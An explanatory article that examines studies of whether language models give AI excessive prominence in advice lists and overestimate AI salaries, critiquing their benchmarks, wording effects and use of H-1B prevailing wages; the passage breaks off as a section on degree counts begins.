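# Do Language Models Overrate the Importance of AI?

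## What counts as overrating AI

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a large collection of text and uses them to continue or answer text that a person gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them what to study, where to invest and which business to start. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), of Bar-Ilan University, found that artificial intelligence (AI) comes up frequently in the answers, often in first place and often when the question didn't mention it.

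A language model's emphasis on AI might be a fault. It might also be sound advice, since AI has become a large industry and it would be strange for an adviser in 2026 never to mention it. Calling the emphasis excessive implies that some smaller amount would be right, and most of the difficulty is in working out that amount.

### How training could produce a preference

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. If given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual methods, which are to train the model further on selected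 examples and then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is entirely public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training used 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a ratio of roughly 130 to one. The gap in training time is smaller. For the larger Olmo 3 model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

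A model's fondness for a subject can come from a small later stage of training as well as from pretraining. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) put questions about 42 kinds of product to 102 models. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models mostly answered Nike, but when asked to recommend one, they mostly answered Brooks. Parikh then took three open models with saved copies from each stage of training and measured how strongly each copy favoured the recommended brand over the market leader. Base models already favoured it somewhat when a sentence read like advice, and training on example answers mostly changed little. Training on pairs of answers, with one marked as better, had the largest effect, increasing the preference by 24 percentage points in one model, 16 in another and 11 in the third. Yet those pairs hardly mentioned the brands. In 260,000 pairs for Olmo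 3, Parikh's search found three in which the better answer named the recommended brand. Parikh suspects that the preference came from the models used to judge the answers, though the evidence for that is partial. A preference for AI could arise in the same way, so a lack of praise for AI in the post-training data would not rule out post-training as the cause.

A model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data includes little or no text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives a cutoff of June 2026. A model's knowledge can decline gradually around the cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial facts month by month and modelled their accuracy as a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau. Sources can also disagree about the date. For Claude 3 Opus, the developer's date is August 2023 and the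 model's own answer was 2021, while *LLMLagBench* (2025) found breaks in the model's knowledge at April and August 2023.

When someone asks a model what matters "right now", the reply may rest on training data that becomes sparse months before the question is asked. Web search can fill the gap if the model uses it. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web when making recommendations in 42 product categories, but it didn't do so for any of them.

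### Three meanings of "important"

One measure of AI's importance is what it can do, and by that measure it ranks very high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, found that leading systems had already matched or beaten experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. It also warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that good test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

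AI's effect on the economy or society is a separate matter, and it can lag well behind. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives did expect effects over the next three years, including an average productivity gain of 1.4%. By December 2026, large figures were circulating for both job losses and job gains. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared 208,000 job cuts with AI as the stated cause to 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. Either figure could be cited to show that AI is "big", but judging whether it is good for employment would require both, and probably more.

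A model can also overrate AI by giving it more prominence in an answer than its relevance to the question warrants. For example, a florist who asks how to throw away fewer flowers may need a better cold room. AI might not belong first in that answer, even if it is extremely capable and is reshaping whole industries.

A model can be wrong on one of these and not on the others, or wrong in opposite directions. For example, a model with an old cutoff that recommends AI to every florist overrates AI's relevance to floristry, but it probably underrates what current AI can do, because it has read nothing about the latest systems. A single score for whether the model "overrates AI" would combine the two errors, and they might cancel out.

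Calling AI important is also different from calling it good. An answer that lists AI as the gravest threat to a profession gives it as much prominence as one that lists it as the best opportunity. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public claims about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, and a count of mentions can easily miss valence.

### Prominence, bias and a library

AI prominence is how often and how high AI appears in a model's answers. High prominence alone doesn't show that the model is wrong. Pro-AI bias is a stronger claim, which requires both that the model rates AI higher than a stated benchmark supports and that it overrates AI by more than it overrates comparable subjects.

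A library planner asks a model in ten separate conversations for the five main forces shaping demand for library services over the next decade. AI appears in eight of the ten answers, which looks like a lot.

The count is a little unreliable. With only ten answers, the 95% interval for the model's underlying rate runs from about 49% to 94%, assuming each answer is an independent draw. She also has to decide whether "digital services, including AI tools" counts as a mention. And asking one model ten times shows her how consistent that model is, which is quite different from asking ten librarians. But even if she settled on a rule for counting, asked a thousand times and got 80% again, she would know the prominence precisely without knowing whether it should have been 80%, 30% or 100%.

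So she puts the same question to 100 library directors, and 60 of them name AI. The model is 20 points above the directors. That might seem to settle it, except that models tend to repeat themselves (in Parikh's tests a model gave its own usual brand 89% of the time when asked to name one), and a source that repeats itself will overshoot on any popular answer. The planner therefore checks e-books, another technology on many of the lists. The model names e-books in 90% of its answers and the directors in 65%, an overshoot of 25 points. The comparison is then

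(80 − 60) − (90 − 65) = −5 points.

The model overstated AI relative to the directors, but it overstated e-books slightly more, so there is no sign of a pro-AI bias. If the model had named e-books in 70% of its answers, the result would have been +15, and she would have had some evidence of that bias. She could not have told the two cases apart with only ten answers.

The subtraction also has a weakness, because a share cannot exceed 100%. If 95% of the directors had named e-books, the model could have exceeded that share by at most five points, even if it named e-books every time. A comparison subject works best when people mention it about as often as they mention AI.

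### What to measure against

Where official records exist, they are the firmest benchmark. They suit questions with numerical answers, such as what a job pays or how many students finished a degree. The usual measure is the signed percentage error, which is the estimate minus the recorded value, as a percentage of the recorded value. A guess of $110,000 for a job that pays $100,000 has an error of +10%. Researchers can then check whether the errors are higher for AI jobs than for similar jobs outside AI.

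Even recorded rates of AI use depend on what is counted. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2026), in *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, reports that more than half of businesses had paid for an AI product by September 2026. The US Census Bureau instead asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the October results, which were 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and lower for smaller firms. A model that answered "50%" would be too high by the Census Bureau's measure and slightly too low by the bank's. The Census series also has a break. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to any business function, and the reported shares restarted at a higher level.

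Predictions can be checked against later events. A researcher can record a model's predictions and wait, or compare an older model's predictions with what has happened since. The model may already have information about the outcome, though. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers' stated training cutoffs don't rule this out. It treats events after a model's release date as safe to use, provided nobody has since added newer information to the model's system prompt.

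The library planner used human answers to the same question as a benchmark. They are often the only benchmark available for advice, where no record of the right answer exists. But people read the same headlines that models learn from, so agreement between them does not show that either is correct. The choice of people also matters, because a model could match one group exactly and look biased compared with another. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

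The remaining option is to replace AI in the prompt with another technology, such as biotechnology or robotics, and keep everything else fixed. This can show whether the model gives AI special treatment, which a benchmark for AI alone cannot do, though it doesn't establish whether the model's view of AI is accurate.

### Four explanations for the same eight answers

A model may rank AI highly because AI really is that important. If so, the model's answers should agree with good benchmarks, and AI's rank should change with the facts, high for a software company and low for a florist. If the model ranks AI first whatever the question, that is evidence against this explanation.

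Another possibility is that the model follows trends, favouring whatever recent text praises, which is currently AI. If so, models should overrate other fashionable subjects about as much as they overrate AI. Models with older cutoffs should favour the fashions of their own time, so one trained on text up to 2018 might favour blockchain where a newer one favours AI. The preference should probably also appear in base models, since they are trained on all the enthusiastic articles. Parikh's brand results are a reason to doubt the simplest version of this idea. In 26 of the 42 product categories, the models finally picked a different brand from the one they first named, usually a smaller one, so being the most obvious answer does not guarantee a recommendation.

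A model can give AI a prominent place because it is following a trend, and AI can still deserve that place, since popular views are sometimes right. How the model arrived at its answer is a separate question from whether the answer is right.

A more unusual explanation is self-referential bias, in which the model rates AI highly because it takes itself to be an AI. One test is to change what the model is told about its identity. If this explanation is right, telling the model that it is, say, a human careers adviser should lower its rating of AI but not its rating of an equally fashionable technology. Base models should show the effect less, because they haven't been trained as AI assistants. A model's bias towards its maker is a separate matter. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when recommending an AI assistant, against 15% for other companies' models.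 That is a preference for one AI product over its rivals, and it doesn't show whether the same models would rate AI above medicine as a career. Models also didn't favour all of their maker's products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

Finally, the wording of the question may lead models to mention AI. "Forces shaping demand over the next decade" implies change, and AI is an obvious example of change. If the planner had asked why people visit libraries, AI might not have been on the list. If wording is the cause, neutral phrasing should move AI and other new technologies down the list. Small changes in wording can matter. When Parikh replaced "name" with "choose", the most common brand across the models changed in six of the 42 categories. It changed in 16 with "recommend", and in 26 with a follow-up asking which one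 the model would pick.

Models react to wording in general, so any experiment that edits a prompt needs a control, including the one about identity. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence and kept the gender the same, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first result alone is not good evidence of sensitivity to gender. Some effects do survive this check. When models inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the gender bias was clearly larger than the effect of rewording. The planner could run a similar check by rephrasing her question in several ways that keep its meaning and seeing how much AI's share changes, before she tells the model that it is a librarian.

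## How often models put AI in top-five advice lists

Trabelsi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models bring up AI unasked. They published it in January 2026 and later revised it with newer models. They asked each model for ranked top-five lists about investments, study, careers and startups. Each of these four domains had five questions, each worded in five ways, for a total of 100 prompts. None of the prompts mentioned AI.

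The careers questions, for instance, asked for industries, job roles, career paths, professions or types of jobs. Two examples are "What are the top 5 career paths right now?" and "List five most promising career paths at present." All 100 prompts included a phrase like "right now" or "at present", which may itself favour newer subjects.

The researchers counted an item as AI if it matched a fixed list of words. Others can repeat the count and get the same result. But it doesn't distinguish a career in AI research from an idea for AI bookkeeping software, and it can miss a job such as wiring data centres, which owes a lot to AI but doesn't have AI in its name.

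"Do Language Models Overrate the Importance of AI?" reports two measures. Frequency is the share of five-item lists that include AI. Conditional rank is AI's average position in those lists, so 1 means always first and 5 means always last. A model that named AI in only one list out of 100, and put it first there, would have a frequency of 1% and a conditional rank of 1.

### The results in both versions

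The January version covered 17 models. Thirteen were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other four were proprietary and available only through a service: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The revised version covered 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the share of lists that included AI, with the conditional rank in brackets.

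| Domain | January, proprietary | January, open-weight | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 99.0% (1.02) | 96.0% (1.51) | nearly all |
| Startups | 100% (1.00) | 92.6% (1.47) | nearly all |
| Careers | 84.0% (1.31) | 60.2% (2.13) | 61.45% |
| Investments | 70.0% (1.54) | 51.9% (2.06) | 41.45% |
| All four | 88.3% (1.22) | 75.2% (1.79) | 75.18% (1.23) |

The proprietary models produced 100 lists on startups, and AI was first in every one. In the revised version, if each model answered all 100 prompts, the percentages work out to 827 lists with AI out of 1,100. These include 544 of the 550 lists on study and startups, 169 lists on careers, and 114 on investments.

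In the January text, Trabelsi and colleagues also state that proprietary models recommended AI at 1.7 times the rate of open-weight ones. The rates in their table are 88.3% and 75.2%, a ratio of 1.17, so the 1.7 may be missing a digit. Elsewhere they correctly describe the gap as 13 percentage points.

January's 88.3% and the later 75.18% come from different sets of models, so the drop doesn't establish that models have become less likely to include AI. Individual models vary a lot: in January, Gemini included AI in about 77% of its lists and Grok in about 97%, and the models in the revised version ranged from 57% to 86%. Adding or dropping a few models could move the average by several points. To find a trend, researchers would have to run older and newer models from the same developers on the same prompts and count the results the same way.

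### How far to trust the counts

In the lists that included AI, its average rank was 1.23. Each of these lists that didn't put AI first adds at least one place to the total, so AI must have come first in roughly three quarters or more of them, and in more than half of all the lists.

In January the researchers tested each model's conditional rank against 3, the average position if AI's place in the list were random. Every model placed AI clearly nearer the top than that, but this is a weak test because models presumably put their most common suggestions first. Health care or cybersecurity might pass it too, but the January version gives no rank for any other subject in the advice lists.

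The way the models generated their answers can also exaggerate a mild preference. For the January version, the researchers set the models to choose the most probable next token at every step, so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of suggesting AI first, a 35% chance of suggesting health care first and a 25% chance of suggesting something else first. Under that setting it will put AI first every time, whereas with ordinary random sampling it would do so about 40% of the time.

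The researchers varied the wording of their prompts because repeating the same prompt would have been pointless. They calculated their margins of error as if every list were independent. For the proprietary models' investment lists, they give 70% plus or minus 9 points, the margin for 100 independent lists. But these lists came from four models answering five questions, each in five very similar wordings. A model that names AI among the "top 5 investment themes" will probably name it among the "five best investment themes" too. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, especially for questions the researchers didn't ask.

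The choice of questions raises the average for startups and lowers it for investments. Ten of the 25 startup prompts ask for ideas for software or SaaS (software that customers rent online), and AI fits naturally into those. Ten of the 25 investment prompts ask for asset classes, such as shares, bonds and property, or for portfolio strategies, and AI hardly counts as either.

An adviser who never named AI in reply to those ten investment prompts could name it in at most 60% of replies overall. The proprietary models reached 70% in January, so AI must have appeared in at least 10 of their 40 lists of asset classes and portfolio strategies. This is better evidence than the headline figure that the models name AI where it doesn't belong, although an entry such as "shares, especially in AI companies" might have counted. The revised figure of 41.45% is below the 60% limit, so the newer models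 could have reached it by naming AI in 69% of their replies to the other 15 prompts and never in reply to those ten.

### Why the researchers now write of prominence

In January, Trabelsi and colleagues called the result a bias, arguing that models that recommend AI almost every time must be following a rigid default instead of assessing the options. They also pointed out that the International Monetary Fund treated AI investments much more cautiously, and that some commentators described AI as a bubble.

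The argument from rigidity is weak because a model also gives the same answer every time when asked for the capital of France, and the researchers' settings made the answers repeatable anyway. The comparison with experts is stronger, but it relies on a few cautious experts rather than a representative sample of investment advice, and it covers only one of the four domains.

The revised version calls the result prominence, since the experiment includes no benchmark for how often AI should have appeared.

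### Was AI a good answer?

Models don't overrate AI if it belongs on these lists. For investments, the case that it does looked strong in the middle of 2026 and much weaker by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Health Care, Consumer Staples Outpace Tech in Second Half So Far* (2026) reports a comparison by the investment firm AJ Bell of 11 sectors in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world. Technology gained 28.4% in the first half of the year. From July to early November it fell by more than 11% and came last, while energy came first and health care second. Someone who bought technology shares in July because of their earlier gains would have picked the worst sector, though someone who bought them in January would still have been up by about 14%.

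Companies that make computer chips, which AI depends on, had an even worse autumn. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that their shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 they had done so two months in a row. The main chip index lost another 6.4% on December 4, a day after it passed 10,000, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*.

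The fall left US technology shares behind the S&P 500, the standard index of large US companies, over the 12 months to November 17, according to a post by the research firm Bespoke in 24/7 Wall St.'s *XLK Has Trailed the S&P 500 for a Full Year* (2026). The index rose by nearly 9% in the 52 weeks to December 2, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Gains Nearly 9% Over 52 Weeks* (2026). An investor who followed the models' most common tip in November 2025 would probably have done better with a fund that tracked the index.

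These returns are an imperfect test. The technology sector is only a stand-in for AI, since it includes firms that have little to do with AI and leaves out the power companies that supply data centres. One year is also too short to judge a "long-term investment", which five of the prompts asked for. And AI shares may have become cheap. EconoTimes quotes HSBC's Alastair Pinder as saying that the chipmaker Nvidia trades at 13 times expected earnings, near a record low, and the supermarket chain Walmart at 40 times, near a record high.

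A later fall in price doesn't show that advice was bad when a model gave it. The models in the January version answered before the gains of the first half, and by June their advice would have looked excellent. The autumn decline does count against giving the same answer all year. A good answer to "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" should have changed between June and November, but a model whose training data ends in the spring can't make that change without searching the web.

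In the US pay records that Trabelsi and colleagues matched for a separate experiment, jobs with an AI title paid 2.66% more than comparable jobs without one in the same occupation, state and industry. That small advantage hardly explains ranking AI first among careers. Because the comparison is within occupations, it suggests how much an AI title adds to an engineer's pay, but not how much a nurse would gain by retraining.

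Pay is also only one thing people want from a career. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) considers median salaries together with exposure to AI, roughly how much of a job's work AI could do. It finds that most projections show better-paid jobs as more exposed, though the projections differ considerably. It averages five of them to identify fields that combine good pay with lower exposure. A counsellor who used this method could recommend quite different careers from one who looked at pay alone.

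Evidence on hiring is harder to connect to the lists. Lichtenberg reported 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres, which are a real effect of AI on employment. These jobs are a reason to become an electrician, but they provide little evidence about demand for AI specialists. If a model had listed "electrician", the researchers' word count would probably have missed it.

The near-100% rate in the study domain covers both prompts that ask for skills to learn and prompts that ask for fields to study. Recommending AI is easy to defend in the five of 25 prompts that ask for skills. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms already use AI, so knowing how to work with it should help in many jobs. Recommending it as a field of study is less certain, because a student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2026 won't finish until 2030. Nobody can check yet whether AI will have been a better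 choice for that student than nursing or civil engineering.

Startups take years to succeed or fail, so there is no useful record of how the ideas in these lists turned out either. But people have also written lists of startup ideas.

### What human advisers recommend

Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor in very young startups, regularly publishes ideas it wants founders to work on. A forum post by Nika, *Y Combinator offers 7 startups ideas they want to fund (Spring 2026)*, gives the titles of all ten ideas from that spring, despite the "7" in its own title. Five of the ten name AI or large language models, and the first of these is second on the list. Sherry reports in *Y Combinator Just Released Its Latest Startup Wishlist* that most of the spring ideas revolve around AI. The summer list had 15 categories and opened with the line "AI has stopped being a feature and started being the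 foundation", according to UrbanGeekz's *Y Combinator Reveals 15 Startup Ideas It Wants Founders to Build* (2026).

The newest list, Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups* for winter 2027, has 11 ideas. Only three titles name AI or language models, and the first of those is in fourth place. However, ten of the 11 descriptions mention AI in some form, and the exception is about what to build once space launches become cheap. One of the ten ideas is to supply data centres with parts such as transformers, which have a three-year waiting time. A word count of the full text would therefore make the list look much more focused on AI than a count of the titles would.

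All three Y Combinator lists include AI, so models that put AI in nearly every startup list are in line with Y Combinator. The models usually put AI first and Y Combinator didn't, but Y Combinator doesn't rank its ideas, so the order of its lists may mean nothing.

Y Combinator isn't a neutral judge either, because it invests $500,000 in each company it accepts and its partners write these requests to attract founders. VC Cafe's *Requests for Startups* (2026), on an investor's blog, says that venture capitalists "tend to fall into herd mentality". Models may also have learned from articles about earlier lists of this kind, in which case some of the agreement isn't independent.

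Surveys about investments are less helpful, because their questions leave little or no room for AI. In April 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose the best long-term investment from a fixed list of asset types that didn't include AI, and 37% chose real estate, 23% gold and 16% stocks. *BBH Survey Highlights Global Shift to Active & Thematic ETFs* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that 36% of 325 professional investors planned to put more into thematic funds, which invest in a single idea such as robotics or nuclear power, but it gives no separate figure for AI.

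*AI Financial Advice* (2026) describes earlier work that compared financial recommendations from individuals, professional advisers and models. According to its summary, the models reacted far more strongly to a client's appetite for risk, and their answers also varied a good deal at random. That work addressed a different question, so it doesn't show whether a human adviser would have named AI less often.

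Nobody seems to have given the 100 prompts to human advisers. To do this properly, researchers would ask careers counsellors, financial advisers and experienced founders the same open questions in the same month as the models, request five ranked items, and apply the same word list to the answers. They would also need a comparison topic, such as health care.

If human advisers also included AI in nearly all their startup lists, comparing their lists with the models' could reveal little about frequency, and any real difference would have to be in how highly they ranked AI. Frequencies could differ much more for careers and investments. The newer models named AI in 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists, and the figures for human advisers could be well below those or above them.

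## Salary and degree estimates checked against official records

Unlike the advice lists, which had no right answer, estimates of salaries and degrees can at least in principle be checked against US government figures. In the revised version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 models to estimate such figures and tested whether the models overestimated them by more for AI than for closely related subjects.

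### Estimating 2,004 salaries

An employer who wants to hire someone on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for specialised workers, must first file an application with the Department of Labor, including the job title, place of work, occupation code and details of pay. The department publishes these applications. Trabelsi and colleagues used only certified applications for full-time jobs from fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

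One of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, scored each job title from 0 to 100 for how clearly it described AI work. Titles scoring 70 or more counted as AI, those scoring 30 or less counted as non-AI, and the researchers dropped the rest. "Machine Learning Engineer" counted as an AI title, but "Data Scientist" on its own did not. A human expert judged 200 of the titles without seeing the scores and agreed with the model on 190.

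The researchers then grouped jobs into blocks with the same year, occupation code, state, industry code and wage level, which is a grade from I to IV for how much experience and responsibility a job involves. They drew equal numbers of AI and non-AI jobs from each block, for a total of 1,002 of each in 655 blocks. Most blocks contained just one pair.

The models estimated the yearly salary in dollars from the job title, occupation, city, state, industry code, number of positions and year. The prompt did not include the employer's name, the wage level or any pay figure.

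The researchers scored each answer by its signed percentage error against the recorded wage. The average error was +11.03% for AI jobs and +3.51% for the matched jobs, a gap of 7.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.24 to 8.81). If both jobs in a pair paid $120,000, errors of this size would produce estimates of about $133,200 for the AI job and $124,200 for the other, a difference of about $9,000.

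The gap matters more than the 11%, because a model might overestimate all technology salaries, much as the library planner's model overstated e-books as well as AI. The researchers calculated the gap with a regression, which in simplified form is

error = β × AI + model effect + block effect + noise.

AI is 1 for an AI job and 0 for any other, so β is the gap between AI jobs and other jobs. The model effect accounts for some models guessing higher than others overall. With the block effect, the regression compares jobs only within the same block, so it never compares a job in California with one in Ohio.

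The result doesn't depend much on the method. An estimate can be at most 100% too low but any amount too high, so a few very high guesses could raise the average percentage error. When Trabelsi and colleagues instead used the logarithm of the ratio of estimate to recorded wage, which treats both directions alike, the ratio was 7.09% higher for AI jobs. Giving every block equal weight increased the gap to 8.51 points. Leaving out Qwen3.6-27B, which had sorted the titles, gave a gap of 7.71 points.

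All 11 models had a positive gap. The gap was between 4.6 and 8.8 points for ten of them and 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without DeepSeek, the average gap is about 6.4 points.

The January version of the paper had an earlier form of this experiment, with 14 models and 2,000 job titles from a single year. It also found that models overestimated AI salaries more than other salaries, especially the proprietary models. But it didn't match jobs on wage level, so the AI jobs could have been more senior or more junior than the jobs they were compared with. In the revised version, the proprietary models no longer stand out. Their gaps average about 7.0 points, compared with 7.8 for the open-weight models (6.0 without DeepSeek).

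### Changing only the title

Two jobs in the same block can still differ in other ways, such as the city. To isolate the effect of the job title, the researchers swapped the two titles in each of the 495 blocks with exactly one pair.

Suppose one job is a machine learning engineer in San Jose and the other is a software engineer in Fresno. The model estimates the salary of each job twice, once under each title. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any systematic difference between the two San Jose estimates comes from the title.

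For each job, the researchers calculated

change = ln(estimate with AI title) − ln(estimate with other title)

and averaged it over both jobs in each pair, all the pairs and all the models. Converted back to a percentage, the AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% (95% interval 8.99 to 11.35). The increase was 10.54% for open-weight models and 9.54% for proprietary ones.

That increase isn't an error in itself, because a title carries information about pay. A model that gave the same salary to a machine learning engineer and a web designer would be ignoring something useful. So Trabelsi and colleagues compared the increase with the recorded wages in the same pairs, which were 2.66% higher for the AI jobs. Both figures are proportional, so the comparison is a division:

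1.1017 / 1.0266 = 1.0732.

For a job paying $100,000, an AI title raised the models' average estimate by $10,170, while the records suggest an increase of $2,660. The models' ratio of AI to non-AI pay was therefore 7.32% higher than the ratio in the records.

The swap replaces the whole title, so the two titles can differ in more than AI. If the pair is "Software Engineer" and "Senior Machine Learning Engineer", some of the increase comes from "Senior". Matching on wage level doesn't prevent this, because employers word their titles inconsistently and the models never saw the level. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't isolate the word "AI" and can't determine what the job would have paid under the other title.

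A tighter test would change only the job title, from "Senior Software Engineer" to "Senior AI Software Engineer", and could also try "Senior Security Software Engineer". If adding "Security" led to the same overestimate as adding "AI", the problem would be with specialist titles in general.

### What a prevailing wage measures

Both results hold only if the recorded wage is what the job pays, but the paper's appendix gives the outcome as the "prevailing wage", which is a different measure.

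The Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* defines the prevailing wage as the average wage of similarly employed workers in a particular occupation and area. An employer hiring on an H-1B visa must pay at least that wage or what it pays its own workers with similar skills and qualifications, whichever is higher. Many employers pay more than the prevailing wage.

The prevailing wage calculation has little to do with the job's title. According to the Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026), officials first choose an occupation code by comparing the job's description, title and requirements with standard occupational information. They then choose a wage level, starting at Level I and moving up if the job demands more education, experience or skill than is normal for the occupation. Finally, they look up the wage for that occupation,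 area and level in a government survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. Level I is at about the 17th percentile of wages in the survey, Level II at the 34th, Level III at the 50th and Level IV at the 67th. The department proposed raising all four levels in March 2026, after the applications in the experiment.

An employer can also calculate the prevailing wage itself or take it from a private survey, which might list separate wages for AI jobs. Trabelsi and colleagues kept only applications that stated a wage level, which probably excluded most of those that relied on private surveys.

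A job title affects the prevailing wage by helping to determine the occupation code and the level, and the experiment matched jobs on both. Within a block, a machine learning engineer and a software engineer in the same city would therefore normally have the same prevailing wage, even if their employers paid them different salaries.

This could produce the whole result even if the models estimated every salary correctly. Suppose the prevailing wage for both jobs is $120,000, the software engineer earns $126,000 and the machine learning engineer earns $135,000. A model that estimated both salaries exactly would have errors of +5% and +12.5% against the prevailing wage, a gap of 7.5 points, the same as in the experiment. More generally, if employers pay AI workers a% above the prevailing wage and the matched workers b% above it, perfect salary estimates would produce a gap of a − b points.

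In the January version, Trabelsi and colleagues replied to a related objection, that the models may favour AI because it really is valuable. They argued that the wage analysis deals with this by measuring how much more the models overestimate pay for AI jobs than for matched jobs. This subtraction removes any shortfall in the benchmark that affects both jobs equally, but it can't remove a real pay premium for AI jobs that the benchmark misses.

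The Department of Labor analysed more than three million applications from fiscal years 2020 to 2025 and found that the average offered wage was $121,908, 9% above the average prevailing wage of $111,717. It also describes an application for a data scientist in Florida, with a prevailing wage of $75,691 and an offered wage of $119,028. A model that guessed the offered wage exactly would have an error of +57% when checked against the prevailing wage. The department uses its figures to argue that prevailing wages are too low, so it has an interest in showing a large gap, but both averages come from the employers' own applications.

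If the matched jobs in the experiment paid 9% above the prevailing wage, the models' estimates for them, which were on average 3.5% above that wage, would be about 5% below real pay. If the AI jobs also paid 9% above the prevailing wage, the estimates for those would be about 2% above real pay. This conversion is rough because the 9% covers all H-1B jobs and doesn't show how AI jobs differ from the matched ones.

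The 2.66% difference in recorded wages may also be mostly about geography. Prevailing wages for jobs that share a year, state, occupation and level can hardly differ except by area within the state, and the AI jobs may have been in more expensive cities more often. The title swap keeps the city fixed, so dividing 1.1017 by 1.0266 may compare the effect of a title with an effect of location. Changing only the title should leave an estimate of the prevailing wage roughly unchanged, but it should change an estimate of the salary by whatever AI titles really add, which the 2.66% doesn't measure. The 2.66% would also be a poor guide to whether retraining for AI pays, which is what the discussion of career advice used it for.

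The objection may rest on a wording error. The application files have a separate column for the wage the employer offers, and Trabelsi and colleagues kept only records in which that column held a single positive figure. That step makes more sense if they used the offered wage as the outcome. But the appendix refers to the prevailing wage again when it describes the title swap, so a reader can't be sure.

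Either way, this is easy to check, because the researchers have the models' 22,044 answers and the files list both wages for the same applications. They could calculate the models' errors against each wage and report both gaps. If the gap is still about seven points with the offered wage, the salary experiment is strong evidence of pro-AI bias. If it falls to one or two points, the models were mostly right about AI pay.

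### How much more AI work pays

Other evidence on pay, mostly from job advertisements, can show whether a 10% increase for an AI title is reasonable. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* (2026) describes a study of more than 10 million British advertisements. For otherwise comparable candidates, AI skills were associated with a 23% higher salary, and a master's degree with a 13% higher salary. By that standard, the models' increase would be too small.

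Estimates of the premium vary a great deal with the comparison, though. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) reviews several, including British estimates of around 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills and 5.8% for digital skills within the same role. It also cites Alekseeva and colleagues (2021), who found a premium for AI skills even within the same firm and job title. The 23% figure also appears in the review, so it is one estimate reported in two places.

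*New Skills, Higher Pay* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) reports a much smaller figure, based on more than 53 million American job advertisements. The paper examines skills that employers rarely requested in 2010 and 2011 but often requested later. Advertisements that listed at least one such skill offered 2% to 4% more pay than others in the same year with the same detailed occupation, industry, firm and county. These skills include AI but also many other computing and analytical skills, so the premium for AI alone could be higher or lower.

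None of these comparisons exactly matches the title swap. The visa records compare jobs within one occupation and at one wage level, which should make the right premium smaller than 23%. But the models weren't told the employer. If AI jobs are more common at firms that pay everybody well, a sensible estimate for an AI title should be higher partly for that reason, which a comparison within a single firm leaves out. So 2% to 4% is probably too strict a standard. A true premium of 5% to 10% would fit most of this evidence, which would make the models' 10% either about right or somewhat too high.

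*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) points out that the pay premiums in advertisements are correlations, so AI workers might earn more because of other things about them. In its own experiment, recruiters chose whom they would interview from invented CVs with different AI skills. For software engineers, AI skills with an online certificate led to the highest interview rates, up to 72%. Employers evidently value the skills, but interview rates don't show how much they would pay for them. CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* describes a survey by the pay-data company Payscale, in which more than 60% of companies had updated their job listings to look for AI skills, but not all were willing to pay extra. That survey covers people who use AI in any kind of job, whereas the visa records cover people with AI in their job title.

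### Estimating how many people graduate

The second experiment avoids the problem with wages by using counts of degrees. Every year, American colleges report to the National Center for Education Statistics how many degrees and certificates each programme awards. Artificial intelligence has its own code in this system. Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI programmes with those in 15 neighbouring computing fields, including computer science, information technology and cybersecurity.

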